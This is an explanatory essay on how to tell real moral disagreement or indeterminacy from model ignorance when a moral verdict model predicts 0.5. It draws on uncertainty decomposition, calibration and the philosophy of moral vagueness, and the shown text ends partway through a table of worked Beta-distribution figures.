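# Telling moral indeterminacy from model ignorance in predicted verdict probabilities

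## Two reasons a model may predict 0.5

A moral verdict model is a machine-learning system that takes a description of an act and returns the probability that a person would judge the act wrong. Researchers train these models on large collections of human judgments and use them to study a community's norms and to steer other programs away from text most readers would find objectionable. A prediction close to 1 or 0 is fairly easy to interpret, but a prediction of 0.5 is harder because it can arise in two ways. People may disagree about the act no matter how much they learn about it, or they may agree while the model lacks the information to predict their judgment.

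Two invented cases show the difference. A week before a wedding, the groom's oldest friend learns that the bride had a brief affair two years earlier. She asks him to keep quiet, and he does. Suppose that 1,000 adults read the full story and 500 judge his silence wrong. The survey's organisers then answer every factual question the readers raise, let them argue for an afternoon, and ask again. Some people switch in each direction, but about half still judge his silence wrong. A verdict model, given the story, returns 0.5.

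Suppose a taxi driver in Tehran waves away the fare, saying "Be my guest this time", and the passenger thanks him and leaves without paying. Suppose also that 960 of 1,000 adults who grew up in Iran judge the passenger wrong. The driver's offer is part of *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers that the listener should decline. The model's training data contain many stories about gifts and unpaid bills but none about taarof, so it also predicts 0.5 in this case.

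Both cases have real counterparts, though messier ones. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the full count of verdicts on each. Agreement ranged from complete consensus to an even split. The near-even splits might not last if more people voted or voters knew more about the situation. The dilemmas have about 32 verdicts each on average, few enough for chance alone to shift an observed share by some 9 percentage points either way, and the voters knew only what the poster told them.

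The taxi ride comes from *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), which used 450 role-play scenes to test whether language models can handle taarof. Where the custom applied, native Persian speakers gave the expected reply 81.8% of the time, and five language models, all since superseded, gave it 34% to 42% of the time. Agreement among the native speakers was therefore high but well below the 96% in the invented case. The test also scored replies in a conversation, not predicted probabilities of a verdict.

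### How a verdict model arrives at a number

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) built an early verdict model from the same Reddit forum. Its data had 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 votes, with a median of eight votes per anecdote. Voters on the forum can blame the author, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The procedure is simple to write out with only two verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong".

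A neural network turns the text of case x into a single number z, and the function q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes z into the range between 0 and 1. The result, q, is the *verdict probability*: the probability a model gives to one verdict on a described case. During training, a loss function known as cross-entropy penalises the network when q fits the human labels badly. If k of n judges called the act wrong, the penalty on that case is

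L(q) = −k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = k/n. If six of eight judges said "wrong", the penalty is smallest at q = 0.75. Training adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all cases.

If the network does not distinguish the cases in some group, it assigns them all the same q. Assuming each case has the same number of votes, the penalty over the group is smallest when q equals the pooled share of "wrong" verdicts. The wedding story may get 0.5 because it resembles other stories that each divided their readers. The taxi ride may get 0.5 because the network groups it with stories about accepting free things. Readers may have largely agreed about each of those stories, with nearly all of them disapproving in half the stories and approving in the other half.

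Lourie and colleagues noted that a 0.5 from their own model could mean either a 50% chance that everyone picks the verdict or certainty that half of the people do. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found the same ambiguity across research on language technology. Some researchers treat the predicted probability as the model's confidence in its answer and others treat it as the share of people who would choose that answer, often without noticing that these are different quantities. They argue that standard training gives little support for interpreting the probability as confidence, because it settles on one mapping from texts to probabilities and doesn't represent uncertainty about whether that mapping is correct.

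Neither situation guarantees a prediction of 0.5. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a verdict model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. Delphi mostly reflected the social expectations of the United States. When asked about eating with the left hand in India, where people consider it unclean, it answered "it's normal". The custom was missing, as in the taxi case, but Delphi gave a wrong default answer with no sign of uncertainty. Disagreement can also fail to produce a 0.5. One of Delphi's sources was a set of scenarios whose makers deliberately left out divisive questions such as mercy killing, and a model trained on few divided cases has little evidence from which to learn to predict a split. A search for predictions near 0.5 will therefore miss some ignorance and some disagreement.

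### The quantities involved

The model's output should be compared with the *verdict distribution*, p*(x), which is the true share of a stated population that would give each verdict on case x under stated conditions. With two verdicts, the share who say "wrong" is enough to describe it. That share is 0.5 for the wedding and 0.96 for the taxi ride. Nobody observes p*(x) directly. Eight forum votes are a small sample from it, with a standard error of almost 18 percentage points when the true share is one half.

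The population matters because different groups judge differently. Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that in the taarof scenes, native speakers gave the expected reply 81.8% of the time, people of Iranian heritage 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. These figures measure conduct, but verdicts on the taxi passenger would presumably vary similarly. p*(x) could be 0.96 among adults who grew up in Iran and far lower in Toronto.

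The conditions matter partly because of *frames*. A frame is a wording or order of presentation that changes verdicts without changing the morally relevant facts. If 80% condemn an act under one wording and 20% under another, a survey that gives each wording to half its respondents will show an even split that neither wording produces. Such effects can be large in language models. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant text with a negative tone lowered the average probability that a small model, Qwen3-4B, gave to "the author is wrong" from 48.5% to 12.4%. For the larger GPT-4.1, the average fell only from 6.1% to 5.4%. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a story from another perspective also flips models' verdicts. Human readers may be more or less sensitive to framing than these models.

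Statisticians call the two sources of doubt *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in verdicts that remains once the verdict distribution is known, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what that distribution is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the general distinction with two questions whose possible answers are "head" and "tail". Someone about to toss a fair coin gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and further study can't improve that prediction. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means head or tail may also say 0.5, but a dictionary would show that it means head. The wedding is like the coin toss, and the taxi ride is like the Swahili word. Most real cases will have some of each kind of uncertainty. Even the taxi ride has a little aleatoric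 uncertainty, since 4% of the judges excuse the passenger.

A common measure of spread is *entropy*, which for two verdicts and in units of bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, so the model's output of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases. The true distribution also has an entropy of 1 bit for the wedding, H(0.5), but only about 0.24 bits for the taxi ride, H(0.96). A model that learned the custom would cut its entropy on the taxi ride by roughly three quarters, while its entropy on the wedding already matches that of the true distribution. But this comparison uses p*(x), which the model's user does not have.

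*First-order calibration* is a useful property, but it does not show which reason explains a prediction of 0.5. It means that among cases where a verdict is given probability q, a share q receive that verdict. Baan and colleagues give the usual illustration that of 100 predictions made with probability 0.9, 90 should prove correct. If one randomly chosen person judges each of 100 cases like the wedding, all with a prediction of 0.5, about 50 verdicts will be "wrong". Now suppose the prediction is still 0.5 for each of 100 cases, but 96% of people condemn the act in half of them and 4% condemn it in the other half. The expected number of "wrong" verdicts is 48 plus 2, which is again 50.

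*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) illustrates the two reasons with X-rays. A model may give a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast because the scan is ambiguous, or because the model cannot distinguish between two clear-cut diagnoses, one that requires a cast and one that doesn't. If half of the bones given that prediction turn out to need casts, the model is calibrated either way.

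### What each reading calls for

The two situations call for different responses, most obviously in whether to collect more labels. Suppose the developers collect ten verdicts on the taxi ride from people who grew up in Iran. If the true share is 0.96, the chance that at least nine of the ten say "wrong" is about 94%, so a very small survey corrects the prediction. For the wedding, 100 verdicts estimate the share to within about 5 percentage points and 10,000 to within half a point, but the extra labels only measure more precisely how divided people are. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention that the source of uncertainty matters in active learning, where a system selects the examples it most needs labels for. A system that selects by entropy alone would send both cases to the annotators, and would keep sending the wedding because more labels would not lower its entropy.

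When new labels are unavailable, a system that lacks knowledge can still ask the user, for example, whether a passenger there is expected to insist on paying, or it can decline to answer and pass the case to someone who knows the custom. Changing the language of the prompt can also help. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues presented their scenes in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's accuracy where taarof applied rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. Much of the relevant knowledge was evidently already in the model, but the English prompts did not elicit it, so model ignorance includes such failures as well as gaps in the training data.

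None of this helps the groom's friend. The system has no expert on weddings to defer to, and asking for more detail only postpones the answer. It can usefully report that about half of the people who know the whole story would blame the friend for keeping quiet, and about half would not. Someone who has to act anyway needs a decision rule that doesn't depend on agreement. One such rule leaves the choice to the person who will bear the consequences. Another prefers the option that is easier to undo, which here favours silence, since the friend can speak later but cannot take the words back. People can dispute these rules too, but either one still lets someone act.

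Mixing up the two readings causes problems in both directions. If the system tells the taxi passenger that opinion is evenly divided, he may reasonably conclude that accepting the free ride is a matter of taste, when nearly everyone around him thinks otherwise. If it tells the groom's friend that it needs more information, he may put off a choice that he has a week to make.

According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Bayesian statisticians raise a reasonable objection to this distinction. If an agent must decide now, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, because the same probability gives the same expected loss. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reply that agents can often refuse to decide, delay, or gather more information, and I think this reply applies to most advice to individuals.

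The objection is also weaker than it looks when a decision cannot wait. In both cases the expected number of critics among 100 bystanders is 50. For the wedding, the actual number will almost certainly be close to that, but for the taxi ride, given the model's information, it could be about 96 or about 4. Someone who minds near-universal condemnation more than twice as much as condemnation by half the bystanders therefore has reason to treat the two cases differently.

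### Borrowed terms

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" came into machine learning from engineering and statistics, and applying them to morality needs an argument. Even in those fields, which label fits depends on how the cases are described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the description of each case can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, because classes that overlapped before may now separate. Suppose that nearly all of the 500 people who blame the groom's friend are over fifty and nearly all of the others are younger. Given only the story, the verdicts are evenly split, but adding the judge's age separates them into two lopsided distributions, which a model could learn from more data. The spread was therefore irreducible only relative to a particular description and population.

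The comparison with a coin is also imperfect. The same coin can land differently on each toss, but in the wedding case each of the 1,000 readers may hold a firm view and give the same verdict every time. Chance enters only when a researcher picks which reader to ask, so high aleatoric uncertainty about verdicts does not imply that any single person is unsure.

An even split among readers doesn't imply *moral indeterminacy* either, meaning that no amount of learning would settle whether the act is wrong because there is no settled fact about it. Jiang and colleagues mention a comparison that a believer in objective moral truth might use: people guessing the number of marbles in a jar. Their guesses vary, and may keep varying, even though the jar holds a definite number. On that view, either the 500 readers who blame the groom's friend or the 500 who do not are mistaken. A split that survives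 full information and long argument is evidence against the view, since ordinary mistakes tend to become less common under those conditions. How strong that evidence is depends on what it would take for a moral question to have no answer.

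## What moral indeterminacy is, and whether a probability can express it

A father named Darryl has taken his daughter, who is two, to a park and is keeping an eye on her. He may take his eyes off her for a second, but five minutes would be wrong. Whether he may look away for 30 seconds is hard to say, and measuring the time more precisely would not settle it. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) uses this case, which comes from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, as a standard example of a moral question that may have no settled answer. If 1,000 parents had to say whether looking away for about 30 seconds is "wrong" or "not wrong", they might well divide evenly, but parents can divide evenly for other reasons too.

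### Four sources of an even split

People can disagree about a question that has an answer. Suppose a nurse vaccinates a child with the parents' consent, and half of those who hear about it falsely believe that the vaccine causes a serious disease. That half calls the act wrong, and the other half does not. Everyone answers without hesitation, and rewording the story changes no one's answer. This is pure disagreement, and it would disappear if the false belief were corrected.

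Moral disagreement is harder to resolve. Gamester imagines Fran, who has all the facts about Darryl and thinks 30 seconds is fine because small children benefit so much from a little freedom. Learning more about the park would not correct her view. Even if a panel split evenly between her principle and an opposing one, the question would have an answer as long as one of the principles was correct, but counting verdicts cannot show whether one is.

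People can also agree on a question that has no answer. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives an example from the history of physics. Before Newton, nobody distinguished weight from mass, and people used "heavier than" almost only for things on the Earth's surface, where an object with more mass also weighs more. A rock on the moon can have more mass but less weight than a rock on Earth. Field argues that there was no fact about whether such a moon rock was "heavier" in those speakers' sense of the word. But they all used the word in the same way and might all have given the same reply.

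A moral version can start from a case in *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017). At a drinks party, a man says something to Mary about voting for her as president of their political party. He later learns that her rival, Fred, has much better policies. He remembers exactly what he said, but the words were ambiguous, and he was neither clearly too drunk to bind himself nor clearly sober enough. He has all the facts, and they do not settle whether he made a promise. If a promise would oblige him to vote for Mary, they also do not settle whether voting for Fred would be wrong. Suppose also that all his friends habitually treat half-promises as promises. They would all say that voting for Fred is wrong, and a model trained on their verdicts would predict a probability of "wrong" close to 1.

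Indecision alone can produce an even split when the question has an answer and no two readers hold opposing views. For example, an executor divides an estate by a complicated formula, and an hour's arithmetic would show that he cheated one of the heirs. None of the 1,000 readers does the arithmetic, and each thinks it about as likely that he cheated as that he didn't. Because they must answer, each picks more or less at random, and about 500 say "wrong".

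The framing of a case can also split verdicts. Suppose a landlord ends the tenancy of a man who could afford the rent but hasn't paid it for a year, and suppose that this is permissible. Everyone who reads that the landlord "ended the lease" says it is permissible, and everyone who reads that he "threw a man out of his home" condemns him. A survey that uses the two wordings equally often will produce an even split, even though all the readers respond to each wording in the same way and none of them is unsure.

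Real splits will usually mix these sources. Disagreement, indecision and sensitivity to wording are facts about the respondents, and researchers can test for them by correcting beliefs, asking again or rewording the question. No survey directly measures indeterminacy, which concerns the act rather than the people judging it.

### What it would be for a question to have no answer

Darryl's case depends on vagueness. A series of glances, each slightly longer than the last, leads from a plainly permissible act to a plainly wrong one, with no step at which the change seems to happen. Philosophers call this a sorites series. Other questions seem to lack an answer for a different reason. Williams describes someone with a bag of goods who can turn left to a charity for the homeless or right to a charity for the arts. She may know how much good each gift would do. On Williams's view, which follows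 John Broome's, there is no fact about how much art for poor children is worth one night of somebody sleeping rough. Peterson (2023), in *Moral Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, uses "vague" only for sorites cases and "indeterminate" for the rest, partly because the two can require different practical verdicts. Here "indeterminacy" covers both. The case of the groom's friend, who owes something to each of two people, is more like that of the woman with the bag than Darryl's.

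Anyone who denies that moral questions can be indeterminate has to explain the sorites series. *Epistemicists* accept the surprising consequence that there is an exact length of time at which looking away becomes wrong, though nobody can know what it is. Timothy Williamson, whose explanation Williams and Gamester both discuss, argues that the boundary of a vague word such as "heap" depends on how a whole community uses it, so slightly different usage by strangers would have moved it. Someone who guesses where the boundary lies may be right, but the same guess on the same grounds could easily have been wrong, so it doesn't count as knowledge.

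If epistemicists are correct, moral indeterminacy is itself a form of ignorance. Nobody can remedy it, whereas more data can remedy the ignorance of a poorly informed model. The two also concern different things. A model that predicts 0.5 for the taxi passenger lacks information about what people who grew up in Iran would say. A model that predicts 0.5 for Darryl after training on thousands of verdicts about him may have the verdict distribution exactly right, but the location of the moral boundary is still unknown, even to the parents who supplied the verdicts.

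Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find a vague word's boundary fits moral words badly. Williams argues this using the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. People on another planet use "permissible" to guide and criticise conduct, as people here do, but their usage follows Kant's categorical imperative, while usage here follows the consequences of acts. A visitor would conclude that the two peoples disagree about what is permissible, not that they mean different things by the word. If such a large difference in usage doesn't change the meaning of "permissible", small differences can hardly shift its boundary, and Williamson's explanation no longer applies. Epistemicists have other models to draw on, including the two new ones that *Epistemicism and Moral Vagueness* sets out alongside the traditional one.

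Field complains more generally that epistemicism blurs a distinction that science needs. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but they disagreed about whether the question had an answer. Physicists have treated that disagreement as substantive. An epistemicist has to say about every borderline case what Lorentz said about simultaneity, that there is an answer even if nobody can verify it.

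On the other traditional accounts, there is nothing to know. *Semantic* accounts locate the indeterminacy in language. The word "wrong" has many precise candidate meanings. One covers every glance longer than 28 seconds, another every glance longer than 29, and the way people use the word does not select one of them. A glance is determinately wrong if it is wrong on all the candidates and indeterminate if it is wrong on only some. *Metaphysical* accounts locate the indeterminacy in the world, so that the glance neither determinately has the property of wrongness nor determinately lacks it. On either account, someone who knew every fact still could not say whether Darryl's glance was wrong. A model could learn from labels how opinion divides at each length of glance, but not the second at which wrongness begins, however many labels it had.

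Gamester's own account is for *expressivists*, who explain moral judgments as expressions of practical attitudes such as disapproval, rather than starting from moral facts. They therefore can't explain indeterminacy as a gap in the moral facts. Gamester instead explains the judgment that a moral question is indeterminate. He says a person who makes this judgment thinks that all the non-moral facts together do not warrant a verdict either way. This is itself a moral judgment, because what the facts warrant depends on which moral principles are correct.

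Gamester then proposes a test based on how people try to improve their moral outlook by their own standards, for instance by learning more, removing inconsistencies or correcting for bias. A verdict is *stable* for someone if it would survive every further change that she would count as an improvement. Something is determinately so, he suggests, if and only if it is the only stable verdict that any reasonable inquirer could reach. A question can therefore be indeterminate in two ways. Reasonable people may never reach a stable verdict through inquiry, or some may reach a stable verdict of "wrong" and others "not wrong". In the second case, he argues, preferring one side's verdict would be arbitrary, because both sides are reasonable by assumption.

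This is close to what statisticians call irreducible uncertainty, but the two can differ. If readers of the wedding story divide by age, giving a model their ages removes most of the spread in their verdicts but brings none of the readers closer to an answer.

### Acting when the ought is indeterminate

The man at the party still has to vote. Williams proposes that in such cases a person may do anything that is not determinately wrong, so the man may vote for either candidate. He reasons that a critic who blamed the man for voting for Fred would have to claim that the man had promised Mary his vote, which the facts leave open. A critic who stays neutral on whether he promised has no grounds for blame.

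Williams thinks that he has to decide whether words like his count as a promise, and can't just toss a coin as he might between two equally good restaurants. His decision commits him to the same answer in similar cases later. If he decides that such words don't count and votes for Fred, he can't hold a friend to an equally slurred assurance the following week.

Williams also explains why such a decision feels uncomfortable. Afterwards, the man believes he did the right thing, but he knows he could just as easily have decided the other way, so by his own standards his method was unreliable. A conscientious person therefore avoids such decisions when a plainly permissible option is available. For example, someone who has promised to bring a blue object and can choose between a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork should bring the spoon.

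### Which attitude fits

The man knows that his question is indeterminate. Philosophers disagree about how confident he should be that voting for Fred is wrong. They express this confidence as a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

A credence of 0.5 is the obvious candidate for expressing indeterminacy. It follows from the premise that we should take the same attitude to an indeterminate question as to any other open question, when nothing favours either answer. Epistemicists have good reason to accept that premise. So do people who think that truth comes in degrees and that credence should match the degree of truth, if the claim is half true. Williams points out that some metaphysical accounts of indeterminacy also allow that premise, since people are ordinarily uncertain about tomorrow's weather even if the future is not yet settled.

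The main objection comes from Ruth Chang, by way of Williams, and it applies best to choices between different kinds of value. Suppose the woman with the bag gives a credence of 0.5 to a rate of exchange on which the arts gift is worth 10 units more than the gift to the homeless, and 0.5 to one on which it is worth 10 units less. The expected difference is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the options are tied and she may choose either. If somebody adds a penny, worth 0.01 units, to the arts gift, the tie is broken and she must choose the arts gift. But people who actually face a choice like this remain as torn as before when a penny is added, so their state of mind does not seem to be an even division of credence.

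Field rejects 0.5 for a different reason. He starts from the idea that it is misguided to speculate about a question that one takes to have no determinate answer. If so, a person should believe a claim A only as far as she thinks that A is *determinately* the case. Field writes DA for "it is determinate that A" and defines the degree of belief Q by

Q(A) = P(DA),

where P is an ordinary probability function that he uses purely as a device for constructing Q. Whatever probability P gives to there being no determinate fact goes to neither side, so

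Q(A) + Q(not A) = 1 − P(no determinate fact).

This violates the usual axioms of probability, which require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Field keeps classical logic, and "A or not A" still has a credence of 1. The table uses invented numbers to apply his rule to the vote and to the taxi ride from the previous section, as judged by a foreigner who has never heard of taarof but is sure that there is a right answer.

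| | P(determinately wrong) | P(determinately not wrong) | P(no determinate fact) | Q(wrong) | Q(not wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for Fred | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Accepting the free ride | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Field's pair of numbers separates exactly the two situations that a single 0.5 runs together, and this is its great attraction.

Such beliefs are hard to act on. Williams raises this problem for philosophers who think that indeterminate claims are neither true nor false, and who also recommend low confidence in both a claim and its negation. The problem applies to Field too, since it depends only on the low confidence. Suppose people may do whatever they do not believe to be wrong. Then they have no reason to bring the blue spoon and leave the greenish-blue fork, because they don't believe that bringing either is wrong. Suppose instead that they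 may do only what they believe to be permissible. That rule permits only the spoon, but it also forbids the man to vote for either candidate, which doesn't help someone who must choose one. A more complicated rule might handle both cases, but it would need its own justification.

A *credal set* is another way to avoid a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each hold a precise credence and together represent one person's opinion. If the members' credences in "wrong" range from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest credence in "wrong" is 0.3, and so is the lowest credence in "not wrong".

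Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, uses such sets to defend what she calls *modest pluralism*. She treats "indeterminacy" as an umbrella term for several related phenomena, so she sees no reason to expect one attitude to suit them all. She also builds on Williams's earlier argument that the norms of belief don't specify what attitude to take toward indeterminate claims. Bowen concludes that a person is free to choose among attitudes that respect the laws of probability. A set of credences represents a determinate attitude, and a set of such sets represents the case where it is indeterminate which attitude the person has. For instance, "wrong" might be less likely than "not wrong" on every credence in one set and more likely on every credence in another, with nothing to determine which set represents the person's attitude.

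Pluralism doesn't force one answer onto Darryl, the vote and the two charities. But a person who has merely never heard of taarof may also have credences that run from 0.3 to 0.7, so we can't tell from the set why she has it. Field noticed a related problem for his own proposal. The committee's lowest credences, 0.3 and 0.3, add up to 0.6, just as his degrees of belief would if P gave a probability of 0.4 to there being no determinate fact. He replied that lowest credences taken from a set typically break a further law that his degrees of belief obey, and that they discard much of the information in the set. The first reply works only for a rich enough range of claims. If the only claims are "wrong" and "not wrong", any pair of lowest credences obeys the law, and the two patterns look the same.

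A verdict model's output is a prediction of what judges will say, not an attitude of any of these kinds. If judges can give only two answers, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot both be low. If judges could also reply "there is no answer", a model might learn to predict 5% for each verdict and 90% for the new option. Such data would be more informative than an even split, but only if the judges who chose the new option believed there was no answer and were not just unsure.

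### Being unsure is not enough

Dworkin (1996) argues in *Objectivity and Truth* that people often confuse uncertainty with indeterminacy. Someone who has weighed the arguments about abortion and finds neither side stronger can say that she is uncertain without giving any further reason, so uncertainty is the default. Her uncertainty is compatible with one side's being right. If she says instead that the question has no right answer, she contradicts both sides, and she needs to defend her position as much as they need to defend theirs. Dworkin thinks that her defence must consist of moral reasons, because her position is about what morality requires.

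The difference between uncertainty and indeterminacy affects what people should do. Dworkin cites the Catholic argument that anyone who is unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because being wrong would be so terrible. That argument has some force for someone who is uncertain, but none for someone who is convinced that there is no fact to be wrong about.

Tormin, in *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, objects that Dworkin caricatures people who find a dilemma indeterminate. Tormin says they have often examined both sides closely and expect to regret something whichever way they choose. That fairly describes many thoughtful people, but it shows that they meet Dworkin's demand, not that the demand is mistaken. Tormin also claims that Dworkin asks more of them than of people who believe in a right answer, although Dworkin says that all of these positions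 need equal support. Finally, Tormin appeals to epistemic modesty, which seems to favour Dworkin, because a modest person who can't find the answer would say so without claiming that there isn't one.

Dworkin's distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy applies directly to predictions. A predicted probability of 0.5 shows at most that the model's training did not favour either verdict, and a person in that position would be entitled only to say that she is unsure. Disagreement among experts does not establish indeterminacy either. Dworkin argues in *No Right Answer?* that controversy among lawyers does not imply that a case has no right answer.

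### The bridging assumption

Any method that uses human verdicts to detect moral indeterminacy needs a premise that links the two. The weakest useful premise is that a stable split among suitable judges is *evidence* that the question is indeterminate. Suitable judges know the relevant facts, understand the case and have had time to think and argue. The split is stable if the judges keep to their verdicts when they see the case again or read a reworded version.

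How strong the evidence is depends on how often such splits occur when a question does have an answer. Suppose that 20% of the questions in some collection are indeterminate, that suitable judges split on 60% of these, and that they split on only 10% of the questions that have an answer. The probability that a question on which they split is indeterminate is then

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

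Hurried or badly informed judges might split on 40% of the questions that have an answer, and the same calculation then gives about 0.27. The result therefore depends heavily on the quality of the judges. Nobody knows the real rates, because nobody has an independent list of indeterminate moral questions to check them against.

Philosophers of different schools can accept the assumption for different reasons. On a semantic account, competent speakers may go either way in a borderline case, so we would expect some to go each way. An epistemicist would expect people's judgments to scatter around a boundary that none of them can find. Gamester's account ties disagreement to indeterminacy by definition, since a question is indeterminate if reasonable inquirers could reach opposite verdicts and hold them through every improvement in their inquiry. However, that account requires verdicts that would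 survive all possible inquiry, and a survey can at best observe verdicts that have survived a brief inquiry.

The assumption fails when judges share a source of error that the organisers have not noticed, as the people misinformed about the vaccine do. It also fails when one side's moral outlook is mistaken in a way that neither facts nor argument will correct. Gamester concedes that his account might imply indeterminacy almost everywhere if deep disagreement among reasonable people is common, and he suggests that critics could respond by counting fewer outlooks as reasonable. But which outlooks to count is itself a moral question, and a researcher partly answers it by choosing whose verdicts go into the data. With a different panel, the same act could move from "divided" to "plainly wrong".

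A survey that allows only two answers can misrepresent the views of even ideal judges. Gamester observes that if people ought not to take sides on an indeterminate question, reasonable inquirers will stop taking sides once they recognise that it is indeterminate. The best judges would then decline to answer. If the survey forces them to choose, it may record an even split, or a lopsided one if they all lean the same way when pressed, but neither result would show what they think.

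Agreement does not rule out indeterminacy. The man's friends would all condemn a vote for Fred out of habit, so a method that detects indeterminacy only through disagreement would miss his case.

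## Distributions over probabilities, and sets of probabilities

Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can give 20% as her best estimate but be very unsure of it because she has little data. A verdict model can represent how certain its estimate is by predicting a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over possible verdict distributions. With two verdicts, a verdict distribution is the share of the population who would say "wrong", so the second-order distribution is a curve over the shares from 0 to 1 that is higher where the model predicts the share is more likely to be.

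### Three curves with the same average

A curve with a narrow peak at 0.5 predicts that people are evenly split. This is the right prediction for the groom's friend, whose silence half of the readers condemn. A curve with half its mass near 0 and half near 1 predicts that people agree, but leaves open which verdict they agree on. A model might predict this for the taxi ride if it has learned that communities tend to agree about fares but has learned nothing about taarof. A flat curve leaves open how people split, including whether they agree at all. All three curves have an average of 0.5, so a model that reports only the average gives the same answer in each case.

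In the X-ray example from Ahdritz and colleagues, the ambiguous scan calls for a distribution concentrated on 50%, and the choice between two clear-cut diagnoses calls for an equal mixture of 0% and 100%.

The curve's horizontal axis shows possible shares of the whole population, not the verdicts of individual judges. Even if 500 of the 1,000 readers of the wedding story firmly condemn the friend and 500 firmly excuse him, the share is 0.5. That split does not put mass at 0 and 1, which would mean that the readers are unanimous one way or the other.

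Researchers obtain such curves by training several models and comparing their predictions, or by training one model to output the curve directly. Curves from either method can be wrong, just as a single predicted probability can.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Let P be the unknown share of judges who would say "wrong", treated as a random variable whose distribution is the model's curve. The mean of P is the verdict probability q, the chance that a randomly chosen judge says "wrong". The entropy H(q) measures the total uncertainty about that judge's verdict.

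Now suppose somebody tells the model the true share, p. Some uncertainty about the verdict remains, H(p), and all of it is aleatoric. Since the model doesn't actually know the share, it can only average H(p) over its curve. This gives the expected entropy, E[H(P)], as an estimate of the aleatoric part. The rest of the total is the amount by which learning the share would, on average, reduce the uncertainty. Information theorists call this the *mutual information* between the share and the verdict, and write it I:

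H(q) = E[H(P)] + I.

Mutual information also has a more direct meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the prediction q fits when the true share is p:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Expanding the logarithms turns this into −H(p) − p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). Averaging over the curve replaces p with q in the last two terms, which then add up to H(q), so the average is H(q) − E[H(P)]. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the possible shares from their mean. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the whole curve is concentrated at a single point.

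For the taxi ride, suppose the curve puts half its mass at 0.96 and half at 0.04. The mean is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is H(0.5) = 1 bit. The entropy at either share is about 0.24 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.76 bits are epistemic. For the wedding, a curve with all its mass at 0.5 gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The decomposition separates the two cases if the model predicts the right curves.

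This is the standard method in deep learning, according to *probly* (2026), which surveys ways of representing and measuring uncertainty. A version with variance in place of entropy appears in Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. If "wrong" counts as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, the variance of one judge's verdict is q(1 − q), and it splits as

q(1 − q) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P).

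The equation holds because the first term on the right is q − E[P²], the second is E[P²] − q², and E[P²] cancels when they are added. The first term is the average variance that would remain if the share were known, and the second is the variance of the share. When there are more than two verdicts, Sale and colleagues split the variance this way for each verdict and add the results.

### The three curves in numbers

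Beta distributions make both versions easy to calculate. The density of Beta(a, b) at share p is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The parameters a and b behave like counts of imaginary "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts, respectively. Setting a = b fixes the mean at 0.5, and a then controls the shape. Beta(50, 50) is a narrow peak with about 95% of its mass between 0.4 and 0.6. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and Beta(0.1, 0.1) is U-shaped, with about 81% of its mass below 0.1 or above 0.9.

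For Beta(a, a), the expected entropy in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) is

E[H(P)] = ψ(2a + 1) − ψ(a + 1),

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When a is a whole number, the difference equals the sum 1/(a + 1) + 1/(a + 2) + … + 1/(2a). The flat curve has a = 1, so its expected entropy is 1/2 nat. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts this to 0.72 bits. The total is 1 bit for all three curves, and the mutual information is whatever the expected entropy leaves.

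| Curve | Aleatoric, in bits (expected entropy) | Epistemic, in bits (mutual information) | Aleatoric variance, E[P(1 − P)] | Epistemic variance, Var(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 50), narrow peak | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.248 | 0.002 |
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
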